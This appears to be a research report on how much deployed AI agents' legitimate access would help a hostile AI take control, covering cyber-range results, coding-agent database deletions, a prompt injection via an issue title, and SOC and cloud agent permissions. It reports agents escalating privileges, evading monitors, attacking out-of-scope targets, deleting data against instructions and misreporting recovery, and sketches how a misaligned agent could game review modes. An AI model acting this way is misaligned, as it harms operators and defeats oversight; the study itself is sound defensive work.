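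The method also assumes that nothing bad happens during the trial. That is reasonable against outside attackers, the threat Abaev and colleagues had in mind. But an agent with aims of its own could make slightly unusual requests throughout the trial so that the software learned to allow them later. Abaev and colleagues suggest discarding rare inputs or having IT staff review them, which might catch an agent that did this only a few times.

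## The view that access replaces some hacking skills but not others

Hacking takes several skills, and a valid account replaces only some of them. An agent that helps run a company's network doesn't need to break into it. But a hostile agent might still need to find the systems that matter, get permissions its operator never gave it, and do both without being noticed. Someone who takes this middle view can agree with Sabien that deployment gives an AI a big head start, and with Narayanan and Kapoor that this doesn't amount to control.

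How much the access helps depends on the stage of the intrusion.

| Stage | What legitimate access does | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Supplies it | Nothing, at the organization that deployed it |
| Finding its way around | Eases it | Learn about systems outside its job |
| Gaining further privileges | Supplies it if the agent manages accounts, otherwise helps little | Find a flaw, a stray credential or a helpful person |
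| Moving to other systems | Eases it where segmentation is weak | Cross into well-separated systems and other organizations |
| Staying hidden | Eases it at first | Make harmful actions look like ordinary work |
| Causing the effect | Supplies it if the permissions cover the action | Otherwise, get the permission and learn how the target works |

### What a valid account provides

Access helps most with getting into a system. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026) reports figures from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre showing that 88% of incidents at large organizations began with attackers exploiting a public-facing application, exploiting a remote service, sending phishing messages or misusing a valid account. A deployed agent already has a valid account, so it can skip the other three methods. But this advantage doesn't extend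 to other organizations, since a hospital's scheduling agent, for example, has no account at the power company.

An intruder who gets into a network has to work out which machines exist, what they do and who runs them. An agent that manages the network may already have this information. Even an agent with very little access can learn a lot. In April 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). Despite their initial countermeasures, it identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

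Gaining further privileges is harder, unless the agent manages accounts and can grant itself more. Other agents need a security flaw or an exposed credential, and some search for one. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) lists examples from Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Earlier versions searched for credentials, escalated their permissions and reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately made unavailable. Some also tried to cover up what they had done. They were pursuing tasks that users had given them, so this isn't evidence of a plan to seize power, and Anthropic described the final version as greatly improved. But an agent that can do this for an ordinary task could use the same skills for a harmful one.

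Access has mixed effects on concealment. An agent already works inside the private network, where people expect to see it, and it may not need to exchange messages with an outside attacker. But its operator can watch it more closely than it could watch any human employee. For example, developers monitor models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI found that models of its GPT-6 Astra class could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, though mostly when testers had told them to try, and perhaps only on tasks that needed little reasoning.

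The last stage may need no hacking. An agent that maintains a database can usually delete it. Damaging physical equipment tends to require specialist knowledge as well as access, but models are acquiring that knowledge. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* (2026) reports AISI's finding in May that Mythos was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

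### Insider access in outsider numbers

Companies usually protect themselves from outsiders and insiders in different ways. A bank has millions of customers, so it uses software to stop them from seeing each other's accounts. Its system administrators need much wider access, but there are few enough of them for colleagues to review their work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that agents deployed inside an organization combine "the hard parts of both" threats. The agents may need an administrator's access, and there may be far too many of them for people to review.

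Suppose a bank has 20 administrators who each make 10 sensitive changes a day, and a colleague spends three minutes reviewing each change. The reviews take 10 hours a day, which two people can easily manage. If the bank adds 2,000 agents that work at the same rate, it needs another 1,000 hours of review a day, or 125 full-time reviewers. Other agents could do the reviewing, but Gekker and colleagues argue that agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and fall for the same tricks.

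Agents also work faster than a human insider, coordinate with copies of themselves and can run thousands of probes at once. But they have no bodies, so they can't plug in a USB stick, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a paper notebook unless a person helps. Keeping the most important controls behind a locked door therefore protects an organization better against agents than against its own staff.

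This is expert judgment rather than measurement. Gekker and colleagues drew their priorities from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance. The paper discloses that several authors work for companies that sell AI security services. The reviewing problem is still real, but it applies mainly to jobs that need wide access. Where narrow permissions are enough, as they were for most of the work Microsoft's network agents did, software can check thousands of agents as easily as it checks customers.

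### How well current models can hack

If models were poor hackers, the stages that still require hacking skill even with privileged access would stop most of them. This defense is weaker now than it was at the start of 2026.

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, is a 32-step intrusion into a small, weakly defended company network. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, by AISI's May update Mythos Preview had reached 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 3 of 10.

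In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It explained that the model had found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine. Access helps least at this stage. Irregular, a security company three of whose employees co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, tested the model on real, current software with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%.

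In December, AISI published a harder test, a range called Zero Energy (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It simulates a company network whose design went through a security review, with no deliberately planted way in. The network has separate corporate, management and research parts, and the model's goal is to gain administrative control of the research part. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost of a run.

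| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (News, 2026) reports that the researchers thought the results supported the "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

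A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI admitted that the models therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise", although they had no login credentials (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, 2026). The results are weaker than they look as a test of breaking in, but quite strong as a test of what a model can do once it is inside, since a deployed agent would usually start with an account as well as access to internal systems.

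These results are much weaker evidence about whether a model could stay hidden. The simulated network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond. It also had no cloud services, one Windows defense was switched off, and the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

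A month earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had blamed the coming rise in incidents on flaws that organizations had tolerated for too long, and said AI had not "invented new ways to attack us", according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). In Zero Energy, however, the Astra models devised techniques of their own. Both statements can be true, because an attacker needs new techniques only where the old ones fail.

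### Attacks that nobody requested

Models also sometimes hack when nobody has asked them to. In September 2026, AISI reported a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its assigned security test. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches organizations through software they rely on, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity.

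An attack like this can take an agent from one organization into many others, which is the step its own account helps with least. Astra also often asked for permission first, but this was a weak safeguard because an automated reply always told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

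Completing the attack takes skill, so some of the jump from 6.3% to 29.2% may come from Astra being a better hacker, and the figures don't show that it is nearly five times as willing to break rules. AISI also found more unsanctioned activity of other kinds, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI says that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

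Some unrequested attacks have reached real targets. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its exercises had taken 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, and some of the agents' activity targeted real people and organizations. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. According to Help Net Security, the agent accessed public and non-public files.

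The Medicare case is a counterexample to the idea that AI will do harm mainly through access people have given it. Albanese described a break-in, so the agent gained for itself the initial access that a legitimate account would have provided. But reading files on a statistics portal is far short of controlling a health system, and the case is no evidence that the agent could have gone further or kept its access after people found out.

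### When access helps a good hacker

Access can substitute for hacking ability, because an agent with an account doesn't need to break in. Access can also complement hacking ability, because a better hacker can do more with the same account. As models improve, access matters less as a substitute and more as a complement. Suppose an AI has to get into a company's network and then extend its control before anyone stops it. The chances below are invented.

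| | Chance of getting in | Chance of extending control once inside | Overall chance without access | Overall chance with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor hacker | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 2% |
| Good hacker | 50% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Nearly perfect hacker | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Giving the poor hacker an account makes it 100 times as likely to succeed, but it still almost always fails. The same account only doubles the good hacker's chances, but that adds 40 percentage points, compared with two for the poor hacker. So a company that gave a weak model generous permissions without harm could be making a serious mistake if it gives them to a better one. For the nearly perfect hacker, the account adds only one point, so restricting permissions would do little good by itself.

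Nobody knows where current models belong in this table. The next version of Zero Energy should help, because AISI plans to test models starting both outside and inside the network. The difference between the two success rates would be a direct estimate of how much starting inside helps, at least on that network.

The table also leaves out two reasons why even an excellent hacker might want legitimate access. The first is that it can help conceal an attack. Haigh expects attacks like those on Zero Energy to be detectable, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026), but detection helps only if defenders react in time. An agent that restarts servers every day attracts less attention when it restarts one it shouldn't. The second is that legitimate access may help an attack get past the model's own safeguards. A classifier meant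 to detect hacking may well block an attempt to exploit a flaw, but would probably have more trouble with an administrator's agent deleting backups, since administrators sometimes have good reasons to delete them.

Better hacking ability also weakens the argument that scoped access stops short of control. That argument depends on barriers that keep an agent within its permissions, and the Astra models have broken through such barriers, at least where nobody was defending them. Operators can use the same abilities to strengthen the barriers. In July 2026, AISI said its engineers had used frontier models to search its own research platform for cloud misconfigurations. But operators still have to fix the flaws they find. Haigh wants organizations to patch exposed systems within hours, which many are nowhere near able to do. He also expects openly downloadable models to match the Astra models'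 hacking ability during 2027, so organizations may not have long to improve.

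## How much access coding agents hold

The value of a legitimate account to a hostile AI depends on what the account can change. Coding agents, which write and run software for developers, are useful examples because several have accidentally destroyed live systems and the people involved have published what happened.

### From an edit to a running service

Suppose a developer at a car rental company asks an agent to fix a bug in the company's website that charges customers for an extra day when they return a car at midnight. The agent edits the code on the developer's computer, where it usually runs under her user account and has the same permissions she does.

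The agent sends its change to the repository, the shared store of the company's code and its past versions. The change stays on a branch, a working copy separate from the main version, until a colleague reviews it and somebody merges it. Merging starts the CI/CD pipeline, an automated system that tests, builds and releases software. The pipeline has its own credentials because it has to log in to the company's servers to install the new version. The new version then runs in production, where the live website logs in to the bookings database with a password.

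| Step | Credential | Who usually holds it | What an agent holding it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | Her login, and any keys saved on the disk | The developer | Her files, and whatever the saved keys open |
| Repository | A token or key with write access | Every developer on the team | The code, its tests and often the pipeline's own instructions |
| Review | An account that may approve changes | Other developers | Which changes enter the main version |
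| CI/CD pipeline | Tokens for installing or publishing software | The pipeline and its administrators | The software that customers use or download |
| Production | Cloud administrator keys and database passwords | A few operations staff, and the running software | Servers, customer records and backups |

Companies differ in how well they keep these credentials apart. A careful company keeps production keys off developers' machines. At a small company, the same person may write the software, release it and manage the servers, with the keys for all three jobs saved in her files. An agent on her machine can then reach production without going through review or the pipeline.

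### When write access is enough

An agent can sometimes change what runs in production without holding production keys. Many companies release each change automatically once someone merges it. If the agent is allowed to merge its own work, or a reviewer approves it without reading, the agent decides what runs on the servers. For example, it could add a line that deletes old bookings whenever the website starts. The release pipeline would install the new version using the pipeline's credentials, and the website would delete the bookings using its own password, so the agent would need neither credential.

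Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, lets administrators mark an environment as restricted, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. Other team members then can't see the environment's settings or logs, but they can still release software to it by sending new code to the repository. The restriction protects the environment's passwords from anyone who wants to read them, but much less from someone who writes the code, since that code runs inside the environment and can normally use the passwords there.

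Write access is still much weaker than a production key wherever people take review seriously, because it comes with obstacles that an agent with the key doesn't face. A reviewer can refuse the change, a test may fail, and the repository records who changed what, so the team can restore the old code (though not the deleted bookings). A company can also require a person to approve each release after the merge, or give the website a database password that doesn't allow deleting whole tables.

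### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what the public knows comes from the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. He gives this sequence:

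1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers test changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided, without asking, to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.
3. It went looking for a token that would let it do this, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
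4. It sent Railway a single API call, a request from one program to another, to delete the volume. Railway's software obeyed without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.
5. The backups went too, because Railway stored them on the same volume. The newest one Crane could still use was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental desks to collect their cars and the staff had no record of them. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Crane's own post is less clear about how long the outage lasted. He wrote that after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the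 data, but that his customers were operating again by then, with large gaps in their records.

Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's April 27 announcement and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

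Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that the agent used it to delete a production volume. The staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file and the nine seconds come only from Crane. Abdelwahab also repeats that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but Railway presumably learned this from Crane.

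Futurism warns that Crane, in turn, relies heavily on the agent's explanation of itself. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. A language model will give reasons when asked, but they may not be what led to the action. The "confession" is poor evidence of the agent's reasons, although the deletion itself isn't in doubt.

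Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token carries full rights. Abdelwahab says customers could already create narrower ones, down to a single environment of a single project, but admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway wants people who use agents as customers. Either way, a token that Crane made for managing web addresses could delete his company's data, and he says he didn't know that.

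### Three other accidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs. He used Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a plain description. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and repeated the instruction in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the production database anyway, including records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realized. The agent then told him he couldn't restore an earlier version, but Fortune reported that he did so himself.

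Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, lost his production systems on February 26, 2026. He blames himself in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a second website to the cloud setup that ran his courses. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

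Grigorev managed both with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a list of the ones it manages. He had left this list on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began building everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old list across so that Claude could compare the two. Claude replaced the new list with the old one, then said it would have Terraform remove what Terraform had created. Grigorev thought this sounded sensible and let it go ahead. But the old list described the real course platform, so Terraform destroyed the platform.

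Amazon disputes the cause of the remaining accident. In December 2025, its cloud division, AWS, had an outage of Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said the outage lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon calls this inaccurate and blames user error. It says someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

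Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, though a person might not have chosen to delete the whole environment. The two versions are consistent about access, since a misconfigured role can give an agent rights it shouldn't have. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that AWS didn't require a second person to review their changes. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Financial Times also reported a second outage at AWS. Amazon denies this, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in the company.

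| Case | Access held | Instruction given | Limit that failed | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for the whole hosting account, found on disk | Routine task in staging, with rules against destructive commands | Token far too broad, no delay on deletion by API | Production database and visible backups | Railway recovered the data within about three days |
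| Replit, July 2025 | The single database for tests and live data | Change nothing during the freeze | No separation of test and live data | About 2,400 records | Lemkin restored an earlier version |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Grigorev's own rights over his cloud systems | Delete only the duplicates | Two projects in one setup, no protection against deletion | The whole platform, with 2.5 years of coursework | AWS restored a hidden backup after 24 hours |
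| Kiro at AWS, December 2025 | An operator's permissions, reportedly | Make certain changes, details unpublished | Misconfigured role, and reportedly no mandatory review | One service in one region, reportedly for 13 hours | Service returned, method unpublished |

### Instructions and barriers

Crane, Lemkin and Grigorev had each told their agents, in some form, not to do what the agents then did. Techzine concludes from the PocketOS case that security rules in prompts don't work as enforceable controls. Such rules usually help, but they are only more text for the model to take into account. A token with narrow permissions limits the agent even if the model doesn't follow the rules, because the hosting company's software checks the token.

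Blocking particular commands isn't enough either. Claude first tried to delete Grigorev's duplicates one at a time through AWS's own tool, and turned to Terraform when it got stuck. Someone who had blocked one of these routes might easily have overlooked the other. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev discusses why boundaries on access matter more than blocking every dangerous command. He no longer lets agents run Terraform, so he reads each plan and runs the commands himself. This is safe, but it gives up much of the convenience that made him use an agent.

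Replit separated test data from live data and restricted its agent to the test data by default. The two kinds of database now run on different infrastructure, according to Replit's documentation. Credentials have to be separated as well as data. Deborah Emeni (2026), in *How enterprises should separate development and production for vibe-coded apps*, warns against having two branch names that lead to the same infrastructure. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent could read a file containing a token that gave access to both staging and production.

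Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro in *Nine seconds was all it took* that an agent like this needs its own account, with only the permissions its task requires. That alone wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because the agent used somebody else's token. The company would also have had to keep the token off the machine or run the agent in a sandbox where it couldn't read the token.

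### When outsiders reach the agent

Outsiders can also gain access through coding agents. Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant that runs as a code editor extension. In July 2025, Amazon released a version with code that an outsider had inserted. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the extension's build system held a token for GitHub, the service that stores its code, with inappropriately broad permissions. The inserted code ran whenever a developer opened the extension and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line tool. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, says a syntax error made the call fail.

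The attacker's own mistake kept the harm small, but the exposure was large. One token in one company's pipeline had given the attacker a way into the machines of everybody who installed the update. An attacker who controlled the tool might have reached whatever each developer could reach.

An attack on Cline, another coding agent, got further. In December 2025, its developers added an AI bot to their repository to sort bug reports. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account that an attacker hid instructions in the title of a bug report, and that the bot obeyed them and gave away a token for publishing Cline's software. Snyk's timeline shows that a researcher, Adnan Khan, had warned Cline of the weakness on January 1. Cline fixed it on February 9, half an hour after Khan made it public. It also replaced its credentials but failed to cancel one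 publishing token.

On February 17, somebody used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was that it also installed the open-source agent OpenClaw on the user's computer (Saoud Rizwan, *Post-mortem*, Cline's blog, 2026). This version was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it, according to figures from the security company StepSecurity reported by The Hacker News (2026). Fewer people may have been affected, since automated systems also download such packages. Cline's extensions for code editors weren't affected.

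The bot's job was only to sort bug reports, and its developers presumably never meant it to release software. But it worked close enough to the release system for an outsider to get from the bot to that system. A list of the jobs that organizations assign to agents would therefore badly understate what this bot could reach.

### What the agents could reach

In all four accidents, the agent had more access than its task needed. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, Replit's agent had been told to change nothing, and Claude had been asked to delete a few duplicates, yet each could destroy a production system. None of the agents exploited a software flaw. The PocketOS agent found its token just by searching some files.

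These incidents support Sabien's expectation that people will give AI broad access because it is convenient, at least in small businesses. Grigorev accepted the risk, against the agent's advice, to save the price of a couple of coffees a month. The incidents also weaken the idea that organizations will make agents prove themselves in minor work first. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the remedies were ordinary, such as narrower tokens and delayed deletion, and that the companies adopted them within days. But they did so only after an accident, and AWS, which has far more security expertise than PocketOS, had both the misconfigured role and the badly scoped token.

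Published accidents are weak evidence of how common such access is. Companies that limited their agents properly have no such accidents to report, and others may not have disclosed theirs. Estimating the share of coding agents that can reach production systems would require surveys or audits.

None of these cases shows an agent with a misaligned aim of its own. The PocketOS agent apparently deleted the volume to get past an obstacle in its task, and Claude was trying to tidy up. In the two hijackings, the aims belonged to human attackers. Replit's agent comes closest to an exception, because SaaStr accuses it of trying to conceal the deletion. But the agent also admitted destroying months of work, and SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data. Ignorance would explain its false claim that recovery was impossible just as well as deceit would. The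 episode does show that operators shouldn't rely on an agent's word about whether they can undo its actions.

The access also fell far short of control. Deleting a company's data doesn't lock out its owner, and Crane could cancel the token afterwards. Railway and AWS both recovered data that their customers could no longer see, because hosting companies keep copies that can't be accessed with a customer's credentials. An agent working for the hosting company might be able to reach those copies too. Kiro was such an agent, and the undisputed damage in its case was the temporary loss of a spending report in one region.

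## How much authority agents hold in security and infrastructure operations

Unlike the coding agents that deleted databases, agents that stop attacks or repair servers need to change live systems to do their jobs. The vendors' documentation lists what each agent may do by default and what other settings are available, but not how many customers have changed the defaults.

### From an alert to a response

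A security operations center (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organization's systems for attacks and respond to them. Suppose a hospital accountant's laptop starts collecting saved passwords from other machines at 3 a.m. Monitoring software raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether it is worth pursuing, a step called triage. If it is, the analyst investigates how the intruder got in and what else they have reached, and then somebody has to respond.

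| Response | Effect on an attacker | Effect if the alert was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | They can't use it to reach others | Its user can't work, and any service it runs stops |
| Disable an account | They can't log in as that person | The real person can't log in either |
| Block traffic | They lose contact with the machine | A supplier or customer may lose contact too |
| Change security rules | The way they got in closes | Something may break for everyone until a person notices |

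Automatic responses to attacks are older than language models. Traditionally, engineers write a playbook of fixed rules, such as "if a machine starts encrypting files in bulk, isolate it". CrowdStrike, a security company that sells an alternative, criticizes these playbooks as rigid and bad at unusual cases. That criticism is fair, but fixed rules also limit the system to actions its engineers chose in advance.

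### Automatic response without an agent

Microsoft's security software, Defender, has a more sophisticated version called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from laptops, email and user accounts to work out which machines and accounts an attacker controls, then contains them during the attack. Microsoft's examples of what it can do without human approval include isolating devices, blocking network addresses and disabling accounts, but not making permanent changes to security rules.

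The system uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models. But Microsoft describes specialized detectors that trigger a set of known responses, which is closer to an alarm system than to an agent that plans its own work.

Defender's attack disruption was already on by default in 2023, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023). Customers can choose how much automation to allow for each group of devices, and Microsoft recommends the "Full" setting. Even under the "Semi" setting, attack disruption acts without a person's approval. To prevent this, a customer has to choose "no automated response" for the group, which Microsoft advises doing only for a limited number of devices.

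Defender needs powerful access to disable an account. Its sensor runs on domain controllers, the servers that check logins on a Windows network, and by default it acts there as LocalSystem, a built-in account with extensive rights over the machine. Microsoft is also previewing a version that can act on accounts at AWS and at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. If a customer connected all of these, Defender could suspend accounts across three companies' services.

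### Language-model agents in the SOC

CrowdStrike's language-model product starts with much less authority. By default, its ready-made agents only produce information, summaries and recommendations, according to the company's *Charlotte AI*. One agent triages alerts, giving each a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation.

Customers can also build their own agents by describing them in plain language, choose the underlying model, and decide which actions the agents take alone and which need a person's approval. The hospital could therefore let an agent isolate laptops at 3 a.m. without asking staff first.

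A system can also go from recommending to acting without any change to the agent. If the hospital writes a playbook that isolates every machine the triage agent rates as malicious, the agent's rating is enough to isolate a machine. The agent has no new permissions and officially still only recommends, so an auditor who looked only at its account would miss the change.

In Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025), CrowdStrike's Cristian Rodriguez said the product cuts triage from minutes to seconds and saves a security team up to 40 hours a week, about one full-time job. This is the vendor's own estimate, but even half that saving would appeal to a team that can't keep up. CrowdStrike also reports that AI agents trigger 2.5 times more detection leads than humans, so organizations that adopt agents for other work may need more triage.

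### Agents that run cloud systems

Site reliability engineers keep online services working. Microsoft and AWS both sell agents that do part of this job.

When customers set up Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, they choose between two levels of access to the resources it will manage: "Reader", which lets the agent view resources but not change them, and "Privileged". A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent must ask before acting. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, the agent can act only if it has both the necessary permissions and any approval the mode requires.

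*Run Modes*, a guide to a demonstration of the agent, describes a broken checkout on a website. The agent finds that someone has set the variable DEMO_BROKEN_CHECKOUT to "true". In Review mode, the default, it proposes changing the variable to "false" and waits for an administrator to approve. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports that the checkout works again.

Microsoft recommends Review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure, and Autonomous mode for test systems and trusted recurring tasks. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* advises customers to start with Review and move to Autonomous "when you're confident in the pattern". This is sensible for ordinary errors, since a fix that has worked fifty times will probably work again. It is weaker protection against a misaligned agent, which could propose fifty good fixes and wait for Autonomous mode before doing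 harm. Review mode also enforces approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. Whether other actions need approval depends on the customer's incident response plan.

Even a Reader-level agent can sometimes make changes. If a user asks it to restart a service, it can ask an administrator to lend it their credentials for that one operation, and Microsoft says the agent doesn't keep them afterwards. This is much safer than giving the agent permanent permission to restart services, but it relies on the administrator reading the request carefully, which people often fail to do when they get a lot of requests.

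With enough permissions, the agent can do almost anything an administrator could do by typing commands. Microsoft says it can execute any action available in Azure's command-line tool, and presents this as an advantage over scripts. The agent might respond to the same symptom by restarting a server in one case and adding a server in another. Engineers could review in advance the 60 or so playbooks available to Malik and colleagues' agents, but nobody can review every command this agent might generate. The customer therefore has to rely on permissions and approvals to limit any damage.

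When a customer activates AWS DevOps Agent, AWS creates a role with read-only permissions for investigating problems. AWS also tells customers who write their own access policies to grant only read-only permissions. In Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026), an engineer found that AWS had recently added more services to the agent's standard permissions, all with read-only access, but that customers can grant the agent more.

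Read-only access still reveals a lot. When AWS Fundamentals, a website about using AWS, connected the agent to its own account, the agent found 1,239 relationships between resources before it had investigated anything. A hostile agent would therefore start out knowing how the account's resources are connected, but it would still need a way to change them.

Azure SRE Agent can also connect to a customer's systems outside Microsoft's cloud, at AWS and Google Cloud, as Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* describes. Connections to Google Cloud start with read access. Choosing write access in Microsoft's settings doesn't give the agent new rights at Google, so someone has to grant those separately in Google's own system.

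Sedai, a smaller company that sells automated cloud management, takes a more relaxed approach. Sedai's *Understanding operation modes* recommends that customers grant read-write access from the start so they can try its more autonomous modes "without delay". Customers who grant only read access have to reconnect their systems later. This is a small example of access granted for convenience, as Sabien expects. Until the customer switches modes, the software's own settings are the main thing keeping it from using the write access.

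### Pumps, valves and power stations

Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps at a water company. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published advice on using AI in these systems in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

CISA and its partner agencies divide an industrial site into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to office networks at levels 4 and 5. Language models typically work at the office levels, perhaps with data exported from the plant. Models that predict events such as equipment failures are more common near the machinery, and some industrial controllers already run small ones to balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. AI therefore has a little direct control over physical equipment today. But the agencies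 don't name any site where a language-model agent can change the controls. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because the agencies were giving advice, not surveying sites.

They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and say language models "almost certainly" shouldn't make safety decisions. They also recommend an arrangement that makes it difficult for the AI to take control at all. Suppose a water company wants a model to predict when its pumps will fail. The pump network sends readings to a server in the office and accepts no connections back. The model can recommend replacing a bearing, and an engineer can decide whether to do it, but the model has no route to the pumps. A hostile model would have to find another way to reach them, even if somebody had given it far too much access in the office.

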